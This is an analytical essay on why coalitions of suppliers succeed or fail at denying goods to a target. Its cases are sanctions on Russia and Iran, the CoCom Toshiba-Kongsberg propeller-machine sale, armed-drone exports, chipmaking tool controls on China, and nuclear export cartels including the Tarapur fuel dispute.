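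The individual contributions also add up almost as they would under summation. A member of the coalition against Russia that acted alone would have reduced Russian welfare by 0.0359 per cent on average. Adding up the effects of all 37 members gives 1.33 per cent, slightly less than the 1.44 per cent that the model gives for all of them acting together. The joint effect is larger because a target has fewer places to redirect its trade when other countries have already restricted trade with it. A country that joins last therefore adds more than it would have achieved alone, 12 per cent more on average for Russia and 20 per cent more for Iran.

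A country's size matters here, but it makes no difference to denial as long as the country is a capable supplier. If China had joined, Iran's loss would have been about 75 per cent larger and Russia's 22 per cent larger, while China would have lost only about 0.03 per cent of its welfare. India would have added 0.35 percentage points to Iran's loss and the United Arab Emirates 0.23. Many smaller countries would have added almost nothing. Chowdhry and colleagues also looked for the countries that could hurt Iran most for each dollar they lost themselves. Ten of them, including China and Russia, could together have caused Iran as large a loss as the whole actual coalition did.

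When countries impose sanctions together, their own losses depend on what they restrict. Acting together reduced the average loss to countries sanctioning Russia by 4.5 per cent, partly because Russian exporters with fewer customers had to cut their prices. For Iran, acting together increased the average loss. The main measure was an oil embargo, which left members competing with one another for replacement oil.

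The figures depend on the data used. *Brothers in arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the study, put the advantage of acting together at only 4.5 per cent for Iran and 9.3 per cent for Russia. The 2023 version used better data on services, oil and gas. Both versions assume that a newcomer would copy the existing sanctions and that no other country would leave or weaken its own sanctions in response.

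Coalition members often weaken sanctions themselves. *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions* (Wei, 2023) recounts that when Western countries imposed much broader sanctions on Russia in 2022, they at first exempted Russian diamonds for Belgium, uranium for France and Italian luxury exports. *The Economics of Sanctions* (Itskhoki and Ribakova, 2024) describes the effect on the Russian economy as mixed, with only a moderate contraction in the official figures. *Why is Russia so resilient to sanctions?* (Astrov, 2026) finds limited evidence of substantial economic harm. It attributes this to loopholes, military spending and the size of the economy, as well as the refusal of China and much of the global South to take part. A large country outside the coalition can evidently limit the economic damage from sanctions as well as keep the target supplied, but such countries' refusal to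 join was only one of several reasons the damage to Russia was limited.

### Do coalitions win concessions?

Drezner found at least four earlier studies concluding that the most successful sanctions involved the least cooperation among the sanctioning states, and none showing a significant positive link between cooperation and success. This is surprising because governments usually impose costs in the hope that the target will change its policy, so if larger coalitions impose larger costs, they should presumably win more concessions.

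Drezner used a collection of sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990 that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott assembled. It rates how much other countries cooperated with the state leading the sanctions, on a four-point scale from "no cooperation" to "significant cooperation". Of the 110 cases in his main analysis, 61 involved no cooperation and ten involved significant cooperation.

His figures on cost agree with the simulations. The average cost to the target was 1.03 per cent of its gross national product when nobody cooperated, and it rose with each step on the scale, to 1.94, 2.08 and 3.59 per cent. The puzzle is therefore why targets that lost more did not concede more.

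One possible answer is that coalitions are bad at bargaining. States may look for partners mainly in disputes where neither side will give way. Or partners may unite around a principle, such as respect for borders, that leaves no room for compromise. Drezner cites the sociologist Johan Galtung's observation that Rhodesia's leaders built an identity on defying the principle behind the sanctions. If bargaining were the problem, cooperation should be more common in disputes over territory or between hostile states, and sanctions with more cooperation should last longer. Drezner found no significant sign of any of this.

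The other possible answer is that coalitions fail to enforce their sanctions. Private traders may smuggle goods, or governments may backslide, Drezner's term for resuming trade. If smuggling were the main problem, extra cooperation should have added little to the target's costs, but it added a lot. Drezner therefore blames backsliding, with the grain embargo as his main example. A target that expects the coalition to collapse has reason to wait instead of conceding.

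He tested this by separating out the cases, about 24 of them, in which an international organisation supported the sanctions. Such support should make backsliding less likely, because it reassures members about one another and makes leaving more embarrassing. Each step up the cooperation scale raised his statistical index of concessions by 0.32 in cases with this support and lowered it by 0.59 in cases without it. The difference is statistically significant, although it is based on few cases.

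These estimates hold the target's costs constant, so they separate the effect of higher costs from an informal coalition's other effects. Moving from no cooperation to significant cooperation raised the average cost by 2.2 per cent of gross national product, which would add about 0.46 to the index. But that same move, three steps up the scale, also lowered the index by 1.78. In Drezner's data, then, informal coalitions hurt their targets more, but some other feature of them more than cancelled the advantage.

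That feature may reflect selection rather than backsliding. Wei stresses that selection can distort the evidence at every stage of sanctions. Targets that cannot withstand sanctions tend to give in when threatened, so most sanctions that go ahead are against states that can hold out or care more about the issue. Governments also choose when to build a coalition. If they do it mainly in hard cases, coalitions will look ineffective even when they help.

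Suppose a government acting alone succeeds against 60 per cent of easy targets and 10 per cent of hard ones, and that having partners adds 10 percentage points in both cases. If 80 of its 100 solo attempts are against easy targets, it succeeds in 50. If 80 of its 100 attempts with partners are against hard targets, it succeeds in only 30. Comparing the totals would suggest that partners reduce success by 20 percentage points.

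Drezner tested for territorial disputes and hostility partly to rule this out, and he controlled for several other differences between cases. But he acknowledges that researchers cannot observe how determined each side is. There is also a hint of selection in his own data, because cooperation was significantly greater in cases where another government was helping the target, and those were presumably among the harder cases.

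Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan (2009) later repeated the comparison with a newer dataset that includes threats as well as sanctions that took effect, and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. Wei cites them among researchers who find that coalitions are more coercive and, under conditions such as the involvement of international institutions, more likely to succeed. These findings fit the positive half of Drezner's result, but the negative half, that informal coalitions do worse than a single state, now looks much less secure.

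None of this work tests whether coalitions achieve denial, because it counts sanctions as successful if the target meets the demands. A coalition can withhold goods without winning concessions, as in the American campaign against Iran, which Drezner also discusses. By the late 1990s the United States had persuaded Japan and its NATO allies to withhold advanced military and nuclear technology, and the sanctions had imposed significant costs, but Iran did not change its foreign policy. A regression on concessions would count this as a failure, even if Iran had never obtained the technology.

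### The states that break sanctions

Research on sanctions-busting, which is trade or aid from outsiders that helps a target withstand sanctions, comes closer to the question of denial. In a 2012 article, the political scientist Bryan Early studied 96 episodes of American sanctions. Chowdhry and colleagues summarise his finding as that third countries tended to cooperate with the United States when the sanctions cost them little and to bust them when the cost was high. This supports the earlier argument that the supplier with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost is the one to watch.

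In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), Early distinguishes states whose firms trade with the target for profit from states that give it aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Argentina in 1980 belongs to the first group. A government trying to keep a collective refusal from failing might win over a profit-seeking seller by matching the target's offer. A political patron is much harder to buy off because it wants the target to survive and may be willing to lose money to ensure it does.

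Patrons may also matter more than past sanctions suggest. Wei finds that governments are less likely to impose sanctions when a third state would break them for geopolitical reasons. Many refusals that a patron would have defeated therefore never took place, so no dataset of sanctions counts them as failures.

Sanctions meant to raise the target's costs may still be worth imposing when another supplier refuses to join, because their effect depends on how much that supplier can sell and at what price. Sanctions meant to deny the target a good altogether fail if the outside supplier can meet the target's need. Suppliers that refuse to sell a state a surveillance system or a weapon usually want denial, so the histories of sanctions on grain, oil and coal are a better guide for them than the simulations.

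## Export-control coalitions and the sellers they missed

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), based in Paris, controlled Western exports to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Nearly every large industrial country outside the bloc belonged to it, yet firms in some member countries sold the Soviet Union banned machines for years.

### A committee without a treaty

CoCom began with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more had joined by 1953, including West Germany, Norway and Japan. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, lists 17 members in all. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), doubts that the founders put their understanding in writing. Members had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions. They kept its work secret,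 and disclosure might have forced some to leave because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, puts the permanent staff at about a dozen and the yearly budget at roughly $500,000.

The committee kept three lists of controlled goods: weapons, nuclear materials, and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members often argued about the last, called the industrial list, but seldom about the other two. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976.

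A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to request an exception, and every other member had to agree. For any sale that came before the committee, this made denial a best-shot good instead of the usual weakest-link one, because the strictest member could block the sale alone. That member was usually the United States. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, the committee approved 836 and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31.

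The veto worked only if members submitted their sales and obeyed the result. Wrubel describes a case in which one member, France, did not submit a sale. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. French firms had already exported theirs to the Soviet Union without asking the committee. Since France would not admit this, CoCom turned down the American request, and Cyril Bath, the only firm that had followed the rules, lost the order.

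CoCom could not punish anybody itself, but in its early years the United States could do so for it. A 1951 law, the Battle Act, threatened to cut off American aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods. In 1949 that aid was worth $6.3 billion, and Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The United States never carried out the threat, and presidents used the committee's exceptions to justify sparing allies.

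Sweden and Switzerland also made some of the goods on the control lists, but they stayed out of the coalition to protect their neutrality. They cooperated informally by avoiding sales that would have caused a serious quarrel, but the Office of Technology Assessment calls this cooperation somewhat unpredictable.

### Propellers for Leningrad

In late 1979 a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, to find a maker of large computer-controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation. Wicken (1988) reconstructs the deal in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study from the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed at least 100 tonnes and could cut ship propellers up to 11 metres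 across. The Soviets insisted that the control computers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, which signed a contract for about $2 million in April 1981.

The machines were valuable because their controls could direct several separate movements, called axes, at the same time. A propeller blade curves in several directions at once, so a machine with more axes can cut it more exactly. CoCom allowed its members to sell machines with two axes to the Soviet bloc, but these machines had nine.

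The companies disclosed where the machines were going but lied about the type of equipment. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad, to improve the electricity supply. Kongsberg described its controllers as the two-axis version it had designed for Eastern Europe. Wako Koeki had already attracted export officials' attention by trading with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, took over the negotiations. Customs officers in both countries could not inspect such equipment and relied on the firms' paperwork.

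Engineers installed the machines at a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviets four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) says the company disguised these four as drilling machines.

CoCom seems to have learned of the sale from one of the participants, Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, who reportedly demanded money for his silence after the firm dismissed him. When nobody paid, he wrote to the committee in December 1985, more than four and a half years after Kongsberg had signed. Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the sale together from a series of clues. The licensing system did not catch the sale in either account. Japan began a full investigation only after strong American pressure at the end of 1986. Norway, which heard in January 1987, was also slow to take the accusation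 seriously, partly because earlier American complaints had come to nothing.

When the Norwegian police did investigate, they found that the propeller deal was one of many. Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Most could control three axes, which was only slightly over the limit, but three orders were for systems that could control five or nine. Wicken gives three reasons why the staff broke the rules. Their division was close to bankruptcy, they specialised in the advanced systems that CoCom prohibited, and many European engineers thought the rules existed to protect American industry. Norway's government may have seen the Soviet Union as a threat, but a few salespeople and engineers decided whether Norway actually refused to supply it.

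Kongsberg and Toshiba Machine weren't the only sellers. Toshiba's investigators reported that employees who arrived to install the company's milling machines in 1983 had seen machines there from a French firm, Forest Line. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union* reports that the Norwegian police had found several other European companies diverting technology since the 1970s, and that American officials suspected sales that continued until at least 1986. So if Toshiba Machine had refused, the Soviets might well have found another supplier inside the coalition.

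### What the sale cost the sellers

The criminal penalties were small. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences. It convicted them only of supplying parts and software after the machines were sold, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale itself had run out.

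The commercial penalties were much larger. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and King's College London values the lost trade at more than $100 million. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although the parent company said it had known nothing. In Washington, members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers, and the Senate voted to ban the whole group's products for at least two years. Large American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied against the ban. The final order, in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*, banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, for three years, and also barred their parent companies from US government contracts.

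Judged by the $17 million contract and the $100 million of lost trade, the sale was not worth the risk if the chance of detection exceeded about one in six. Toshiba Machine presumably thought the chance was lower or expected a milder punishment. Either belief was reasonable in 1981. Wrubel writes that the United States had until then overlooked its allies' evasions for fear of breaking up CoCom.

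### How much quieter?

The new machines could help the Soviets make quieter submarine propellers, and American officials described the damage as enormous. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare in response. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO used to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them only from 10. King's College London found estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

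Wicken is much more sceptical. Norwegian defence researchers believed that the Soviets had been halving their submarines' noise about every three years since the late 1960s, through many small changes. At that rate, noise falls twentyfold in about 13 years, a reduction that some American politicians attributed to the milling machines alone.

The propeller is also only one source of noise, along with the machinery and the water the hull pushes aside, and Wicken thinks the machinery was the loudest. Soviet scientists probably already knew what shape a quiet propeller should have, and skilled workers could finish one by hand, as American workers still largely did. But handwork is slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. The Norwegian government and its experts thought the machines mainly let the Soviets make more good propellers.

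American officials contradicted one another on whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. *Toshiba*, the Los Angeles Times report on the French machines, quotes one official as saying that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". But the Oscar class, which Norway's chief of defence counted among the quieter new types, dates from 1981, two years before the first machines arrived. It therefore seems more likely, as Wicken argues, that the Soviet Union could already make quiet propellers, but only slowly, and that the sale removed a limit on its capacity. The sale was still a serious failure for a coalition meant to keep the Soviets several years behind.

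### Drones from outside the group

In 1987 the seven largest Western economies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members. Like CoCom, it has no treaty, and each member licenses its own exports. Members promise a "strong presumption" of refusal for any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The rule was meant for missiles, but it also covered the Reaper, a reusable American drone that fires missiles.

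The United States applied the rule strictly. For years it sold armed Reapers only to Britain and refused to supply armed drones to several Arab partners. China, which does not belong to the group, supplied them instead. The United Arab Emirates was among the first buyers of its Wing Loong drones, in the early 2010s. Saudi Arabia followed in about 2014, Iraq in 2015, and Jordan and Egypt soon afterwards. In January 2023, Al Jazeera reported, using figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that China had delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries over the previous decade, while the United States had delivered 12, all to Britain and France.

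Even as a member, China would not necessarily have had to refuse. The members had agreed to restrict large drones, but buyers were satisfied with medium-sized ones. The Wing Loong II carries about 480 kilograms, just under the threshold, and Turkey, a member since 1997, has sold its smaller TB2 armed drone to dozens of countries.

Successive American governments then loosened the policy. In 2015 the Obama administration announced that it would consider exports of armed drones case by case, with conditions on how buyers used them. The Trump administration made sales easier in 2018, and in July 2020 it decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as if they were in the regime's less restricted category. A few months later it notified Congress of a plan to sell 18 of these drones to the United Arab Emirates, but the talks stalled. In September 2025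 the State Department went further and said it would review large drones like crewed military aircraft rather than missiles.

The argument for these changes was the excuse Boris Johnson used about arms for Saudi Arabia, that other sellers would step in, and in this case they had. American restraint had not kept armed drones out of the Middle East. It had denied buyers only the Reaper's advantages over the best Chinese model, though these were considerable. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, about three years after getting them. The same year, a Pentagon inspector general's report found that only one of Iraq's ten or more Chinese drones was fully fit to fly. The Emirates already had Chinese drones but still wanted American ones.

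Such defects may have limited what the buyers could do, but they did not deny them the use of armed drones. Iraq used its Chinese drones against Islamic State, and the Emirates used theirs in Libya and Yemen. The United States also lost whatever influence it could have had as the supplier over where these drones struck. Selling Reapers, however, gives the buyers a better product and another source of supply without removing the Chinese drones.

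### Tools that few firms can make

The United States has had more success keeping advanced chipmaking tools from China, because few companies make them. The most important is the lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. ASML and Japan's Nikon are the only established makers of the next best kind, immersion deep ultraviolet machines. American and Japanese firms dominate the market for tools used in several other steps, such as depositing and etching thin layers of material.

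A factory needs every one of these tools, so a coalition can deny advanced production by controlling any step that has no other supplier. EUV is the clearest example. Only ASML makes the machines, so the Dutch government could block China's supply on its own. It stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019, after American lobbying and before ASML had shipped a machine there.

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of advanced chipmaking tools without waiting for its allies. American firms then risked losing Chinese orders to Dutch and Japanese competitors. In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington but published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion machines in September. Each government applied its own law,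 much as CoCom's members had done. Three governments could probably agree more easily than 15, and each of the three had a firm that the others needed the controls to cover.

Eleven months passed between the American rules and the Dutch ones, and Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 49 per cent a year later. Some of these sales filled older orders, and many of the machines were for ordinary chips, but machines bought before a ban still work after it. Purchases of unrestricted tools also grew. In October 2025 the US House committee on China reported that the five largest toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to the country in 2024, nearly all of it legally, which was about two thirds more than in 2022.

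Older machines can also do some of the work of newer ones. A factory can pass each wafer through an immersion machine several times to print finer patterns than a single pass allows, though this costs more and spoils more chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this method to make the 7-nanometre-generation processor in a phone that Huawei released in August 2023. The lack of EUV has made advanced chips harder and more expensive for China to produce, but it has not stopped production.

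China is also trying to become its own supplier. Its firms already make competitive tools for etching and deposition, but lithography is much harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American commerce secretary told ASML's executives that the US government believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML denied it. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular attention from specialists, so it would be harder to conceal and use than the Leningrad machines were.

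By late 2026 the three governments disagreed about how much further to go. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would cover sales and servicing of immersion machines. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that it would give allies 150 days to bring their controls into line, after which the United States would impose its own restrictions on their equipment. On 26 November the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). A few days later the prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The Dutch objected mainly to Washington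 deciding for them. Their existing controls remained in force, and the bill had not become law by early December.

ASML objects on different grounds, arguing that the bill would speed up the development of Chinese competitors. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, since it expects China to provide about a fifth of its sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). But its reasoning is sound, if incomplete. As long as a Chinese factory can buy a reliable immersion machine from ASML, it has little commercial reason to accept a worse one from a domestic firm. A ban would give that firm customers and experience. China was already spending heavily on substitutes before this bill, though, so continued sales of immersion machines would probably slow the effort rather than end it.

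### Who had power over the seller

The table sets the three cases side by side.

| | Propeller machines | Armed drones | Advanced chip tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable suppliers | Several, mostly in CoCom countries | The United States, Israel, China and later Turkey | One for EUV, two for immersion machines |
| Visibility of sales | Hidden for over four years | Mostly open | Mostly open, with one disputed EUV machine |
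| Shared sense of threat | Strong among governments, weak in the firms | None between the United States and China | Partial |
| Result | The Soviet Union got the machines | Buyers got armed drones | China makes some advanced chips at higher cost |

Secrecy explains much of the Toshiba–Kongsberg case. Once Japan and Norway accepted that the sale had happened, they punished the companies, tightened their laws and hired more inspectors. If they had known in 1981, they would probably have stopped the sale. The United States could see China's drones at Arab airfields but could not prevent the next delivery. Detecting a sale is enough only if a coalition member has authority over the seller. To stop an outside supplier, the coalition also needs something to offer or threaten.

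Commercial rivalry did not make up for the gap in detection. French and German officials had told the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1970s that firms would watch their foreign competitors and so keep them from breaking the rules. This may have worked for goods that several firms openly competed to sell, but competitors cannot easily spot a nine-axis machine when its papers describe a two-axis one. Some competitors, such as Forest Line, may also have had reasons not to draw attention to the trade.

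A shared threat seems to matter most for recruiting governments. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse*, an article in a student journal, argues that CoCom held together because its members feared the Soviet Union, depended on the American economy and needed technology that the United States controlled, and that all three conditions are much weaker today. But fear of the Soviet Union did not restrain Kongsberg's sales staff, and the Netherlands joined the chip controls in 2023 without fully sharing Washington's alarm about China. In chipmaking, where the coalition has achieved most, control of scarce technology is the condition that has lasted best.

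The three cases cannot show how much of the difference in outcomes comes from the number of suppliers alone. They fit the view that denial works because there are few suppliers, and so does the lower chance of a complete refusal when there are more of them. But a technology usually has few suppliers because it is extremely difficult to make, and the same difficulty makes it hard to copy, to smuggle and to run without the manufacturer's engineers. EUV machines have all these protections, while a medium-sized armed drone has almost none.

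Technical difficulty also limits the number of suppliers for a time, but not permanently. Only a handful of countries could make armed drones in 2010, and American restraint might then have denied them to most buyers for a few years. That stopped being possible as soon as China had a good enough model to sell. The chip coalition can keep its control for longer because an EUV machine is much harder to build than a drone, but the supplier most likely to end that control is China, which the coalition is trying to keep from getting the machines.

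## Nuclear exports: when suppliers formed a cartel

By the mid-1970s about a dozen countries could sell nuclear technology, far more than make advanced chip tools today, and they competed hard for customers. Yet sales of the most dangerous nuclear equipment almost stopped soon afterward. The nuclear trade is therefore the best evidence that a large group of suppliers can keep refusing to sell for decades.

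The most dangerous equipment makes the explosive material for a bomb. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits easily. Most power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium, while a bomb needs it highly enriched. Reactors make plutonium, the other bomb material, but it stays mixed with the rest of the used fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it.

### Buyers, suppliers and thwarters

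Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) explains the spread of nuclear weapons by the behaviour of three kinds of state. Buyers want either a bomb or the ability to build one at short notice, and Gheorghe calls those that stop at the ability *hedgers*. Suppliers export the technology, and the great powers, which she calls *thwarters*, try to keep buyers from getting it.

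Suppliers want market share, and each contract one wins is lost to the rest. A buyer can therefore play them off against one another. If it has ten suppliers to choose from and invites four at a time to bid, it can arrange 210 contests. Even a buyer that negotiates with only one supplier benefits, because that supplier knows it has rivals. Competition lowers prices, but Gheorghe considers its effect on the terms of use worse. A supplier that insists on inspections may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

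The great powers can prevent this by organising a cartel. Its members agree not to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, and to sell other nuclear goods only under *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. If all the suppliers set the same terms, the buyer gains nothing by switching between them. Unlike firms that fix prices, members of a nuclear cartel give up sales without earning more on those they still make. They therefore need a stronger reason to stay in it, and in Gheorghe's account that reason is pressure from the great powers.

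Whether the great powers can organise a cartel depends on how many of them there are and how intensely they compete over security. A single great power has no equal to undermine its policy. Two great powers can each restrain their own allies, but if their rivalry is intense, each has reason to sell to countries it wants to win over. Three or more find it harder to agree on rules or on how to punish a supplier that breaks them. The table gives Gheorghe's five predictions.

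| Great powers | Rivalry | Control of the market | Spread of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | Very strong | Levels off |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slows down |
| Three or more | Mild | Limited | Rises moderately |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Grows steeply |
| Three or more | Intense | Very weak | Rises sharply |

### Three periods and three buyers

To test the theory, Gheorghe identified who supplied the world's 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She divided the years after 1945 into three periods: intense rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union until 1974, milder rivalry until 1990, and American dominance until 2014. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons in the first period, two in the second and one, North Korea, in the third. South Africa gave up its weapons in the third period. Transfers of enrichment and reprocessing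 plants fell steeply after 1975.

The totals fit her predictions, but they make the change in 1975 look larger than it was. The first seven states include the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which all had the bomb by 1952, when the nuclear market had barely begun. Without them, four states acquired the bomb in the 22 years to 1974, about one every five and a half years, and two acquired it in the next 16, about one every eight.

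Her three case studies are more informative, because they follow individual buyers' attempts to get the technology. India did very well in the 1950s. France offered to help it build a research reactor, and India made sure that other Western governments heard about the talks. In 1955 Britain provided a better design on easier terms. Canada and the United States then jointly supplied a larger reactor, while Indian officials kept the Americans uncertain about a Soviet offer. An American firm also helped design India's first reprocessing plant, which produced plutonium in 1964. India used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in its first nuclear test, in May 1974.

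South Korea tried to do the same a few years too late. When President Richard Nixon began to reduce the American military presence in Asia, South Korea sought a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. The United States put pressure on everyone involved. France agreed to withdraw if it was compensated, much as poorer countries gave up ozone-depleting chemicals in return for payment. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French plant, and the United States threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. A reprocessing plant takes years to build, so after learning of the deal the United States had time to act that it would not have had with a cargo of grain.

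Romania's case is less convincing. It ordered Canadian power reactors and bought a research reactor from an American company. In 1978 it bought shielded laboratories for handling used fuel from a French company, which offered a lower price and lighter inspections than its American competitor. Romanian scientists used the laboratories to extract some plutonium in 1985. By then France had belonged to the suppliers' cartel for a decade. Gheorghe credits the cartel with ending Romania's ambitions after the Cold War, because Romania could not get the foreign help it needed for a full-sized plant. But Romania had also just overthrown Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator who wanted the plant.

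Gheorghe has since developed the argument in a book, *Market of Doom*. According to the publisher's description from Woodslane, more than thirty states have sought the bomb and only ten got it. The book keeps the same three periods and adds China and Israel to the buyers that exploited early competition, and Brazil and Iraq to those that came too late.

### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group began

India's test showed exporters that a customer could build a nuclear explosive with technology sold for peaceful purposes. Some exporters already belonged to a committee that listed goods requiring safeguards, but France did not. It had refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), on which the committee was based. American officials feared that the other exporters would ignore the list if France undercut them, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry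 Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

The negotiations for a new group were a stag hunt in which France was pivotal. By December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend a meeting. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, and Japan was unlikely to join without France. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, persuaded the French in April 1975 by promising that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in secret. The United States and these six countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

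The suppliers settled their guidelines that November. A buyer had to protect the goods from theft, accept safeguards on everything on an agreed list and promise not to make nuclear explosives. Members promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology but did not ban such sales. Because France objected, they did not demand *full-scope safeguards*, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own law.

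Like CoCom, the new group required unanimity, but here the requirement let the least strict member block a tougher rule, whereas in CoCom it had let the strictest member block a sale. French officials predicted that the group would arrive at the least common denominator, and the American negotiator, George Vest, agreed that this was the nature of such activities.

The members disagreed about full-scope safeguards, and the group held no regular meetings from 1978 to 1991, a gap that covered most of the period in which Gheorghe considers it a highly effective cartel. But the guidelines stayed in force, and the United States kept asking individual governments to stop particular sales. American pressure probably had more effect than the group itself, which would explain why some economists call the promotion of non-proliferation better-shot. The pressure worked, though, by changing the decisions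 of the suppliers most willing to sell.

After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had advanced, the members began to meet again. In 1992 they made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear sales and agreed on a second list, of *dual-use* goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses.

### Fuel for Tarapur

India refused full-scope safeguards throughout. Its power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, shows what happened when one supplier insisted on them and others did not. An American company built the station's two reactors, which opened in 1969 and needed imported enriched uranium. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply the uranium until 1993. The IAEA inspected Tarapur but not all of India's other facilities.

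In 1978 the US Congress passed a law that made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. India replied that a new law could not change an old agreement. In 1980 a US Senate committee held hearings on whether to send India about 38 tons of fuel for which applications were still pending. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said in the Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982) that the United States had released two shipments but only one had arrived.

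In July 1982 the United States, which was refusing to supply Tarapur, proposed that France provide the fuel instead. According to Business India (1993), if the United States had broken its agreement, India could have claimed the right to end safeguards on Tarapur's used fuel and extract the plutonium. French fuel allowed the United States to obey its own law while keeping inspectors at Tarapur.

France agreed to supply fuel on the 1963 terms, then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993. Narasimha Rao told parliament in October 1982 that India would not accept this, and France dropped the demand. *Indo-French Ties*, an Indian editorial of the time in the Girilal Jain Archive, doubted that France would have done so without other considerations, and noted that India was also buying French aircraft. The first French fuel arrived in May 1983 as a gas, which Indian plants turned into fuel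 rods. The early American fuel had come as finished rods, so the change of supplier also gave India practice in making them.

France joined the NPT in 1992. *France stops supply of uranium* (Down To Earth, July 1993) reported that France would end deliveries, and the 1963 agreement expired that October. According to Nuclear Engineering International, China was the next supplier. China had also joined the NPT in 1992, but it did not join the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004, so the group's new rule did not apply to it.

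Russia followed, although it was a member. It delivered 58 tonnes in January and February 2001, which Zee News reported would last five to six years, and stopped supplies in 2004. In March 2006 it agreed to send more under a clause that lets members supply fuel to prevent a nuclear hazard (RFE/RL 2006). The United States expressed reservations. Russia read this emergency clause generously, since the 60 tonnes it promised were enough to run the plant for about five years.

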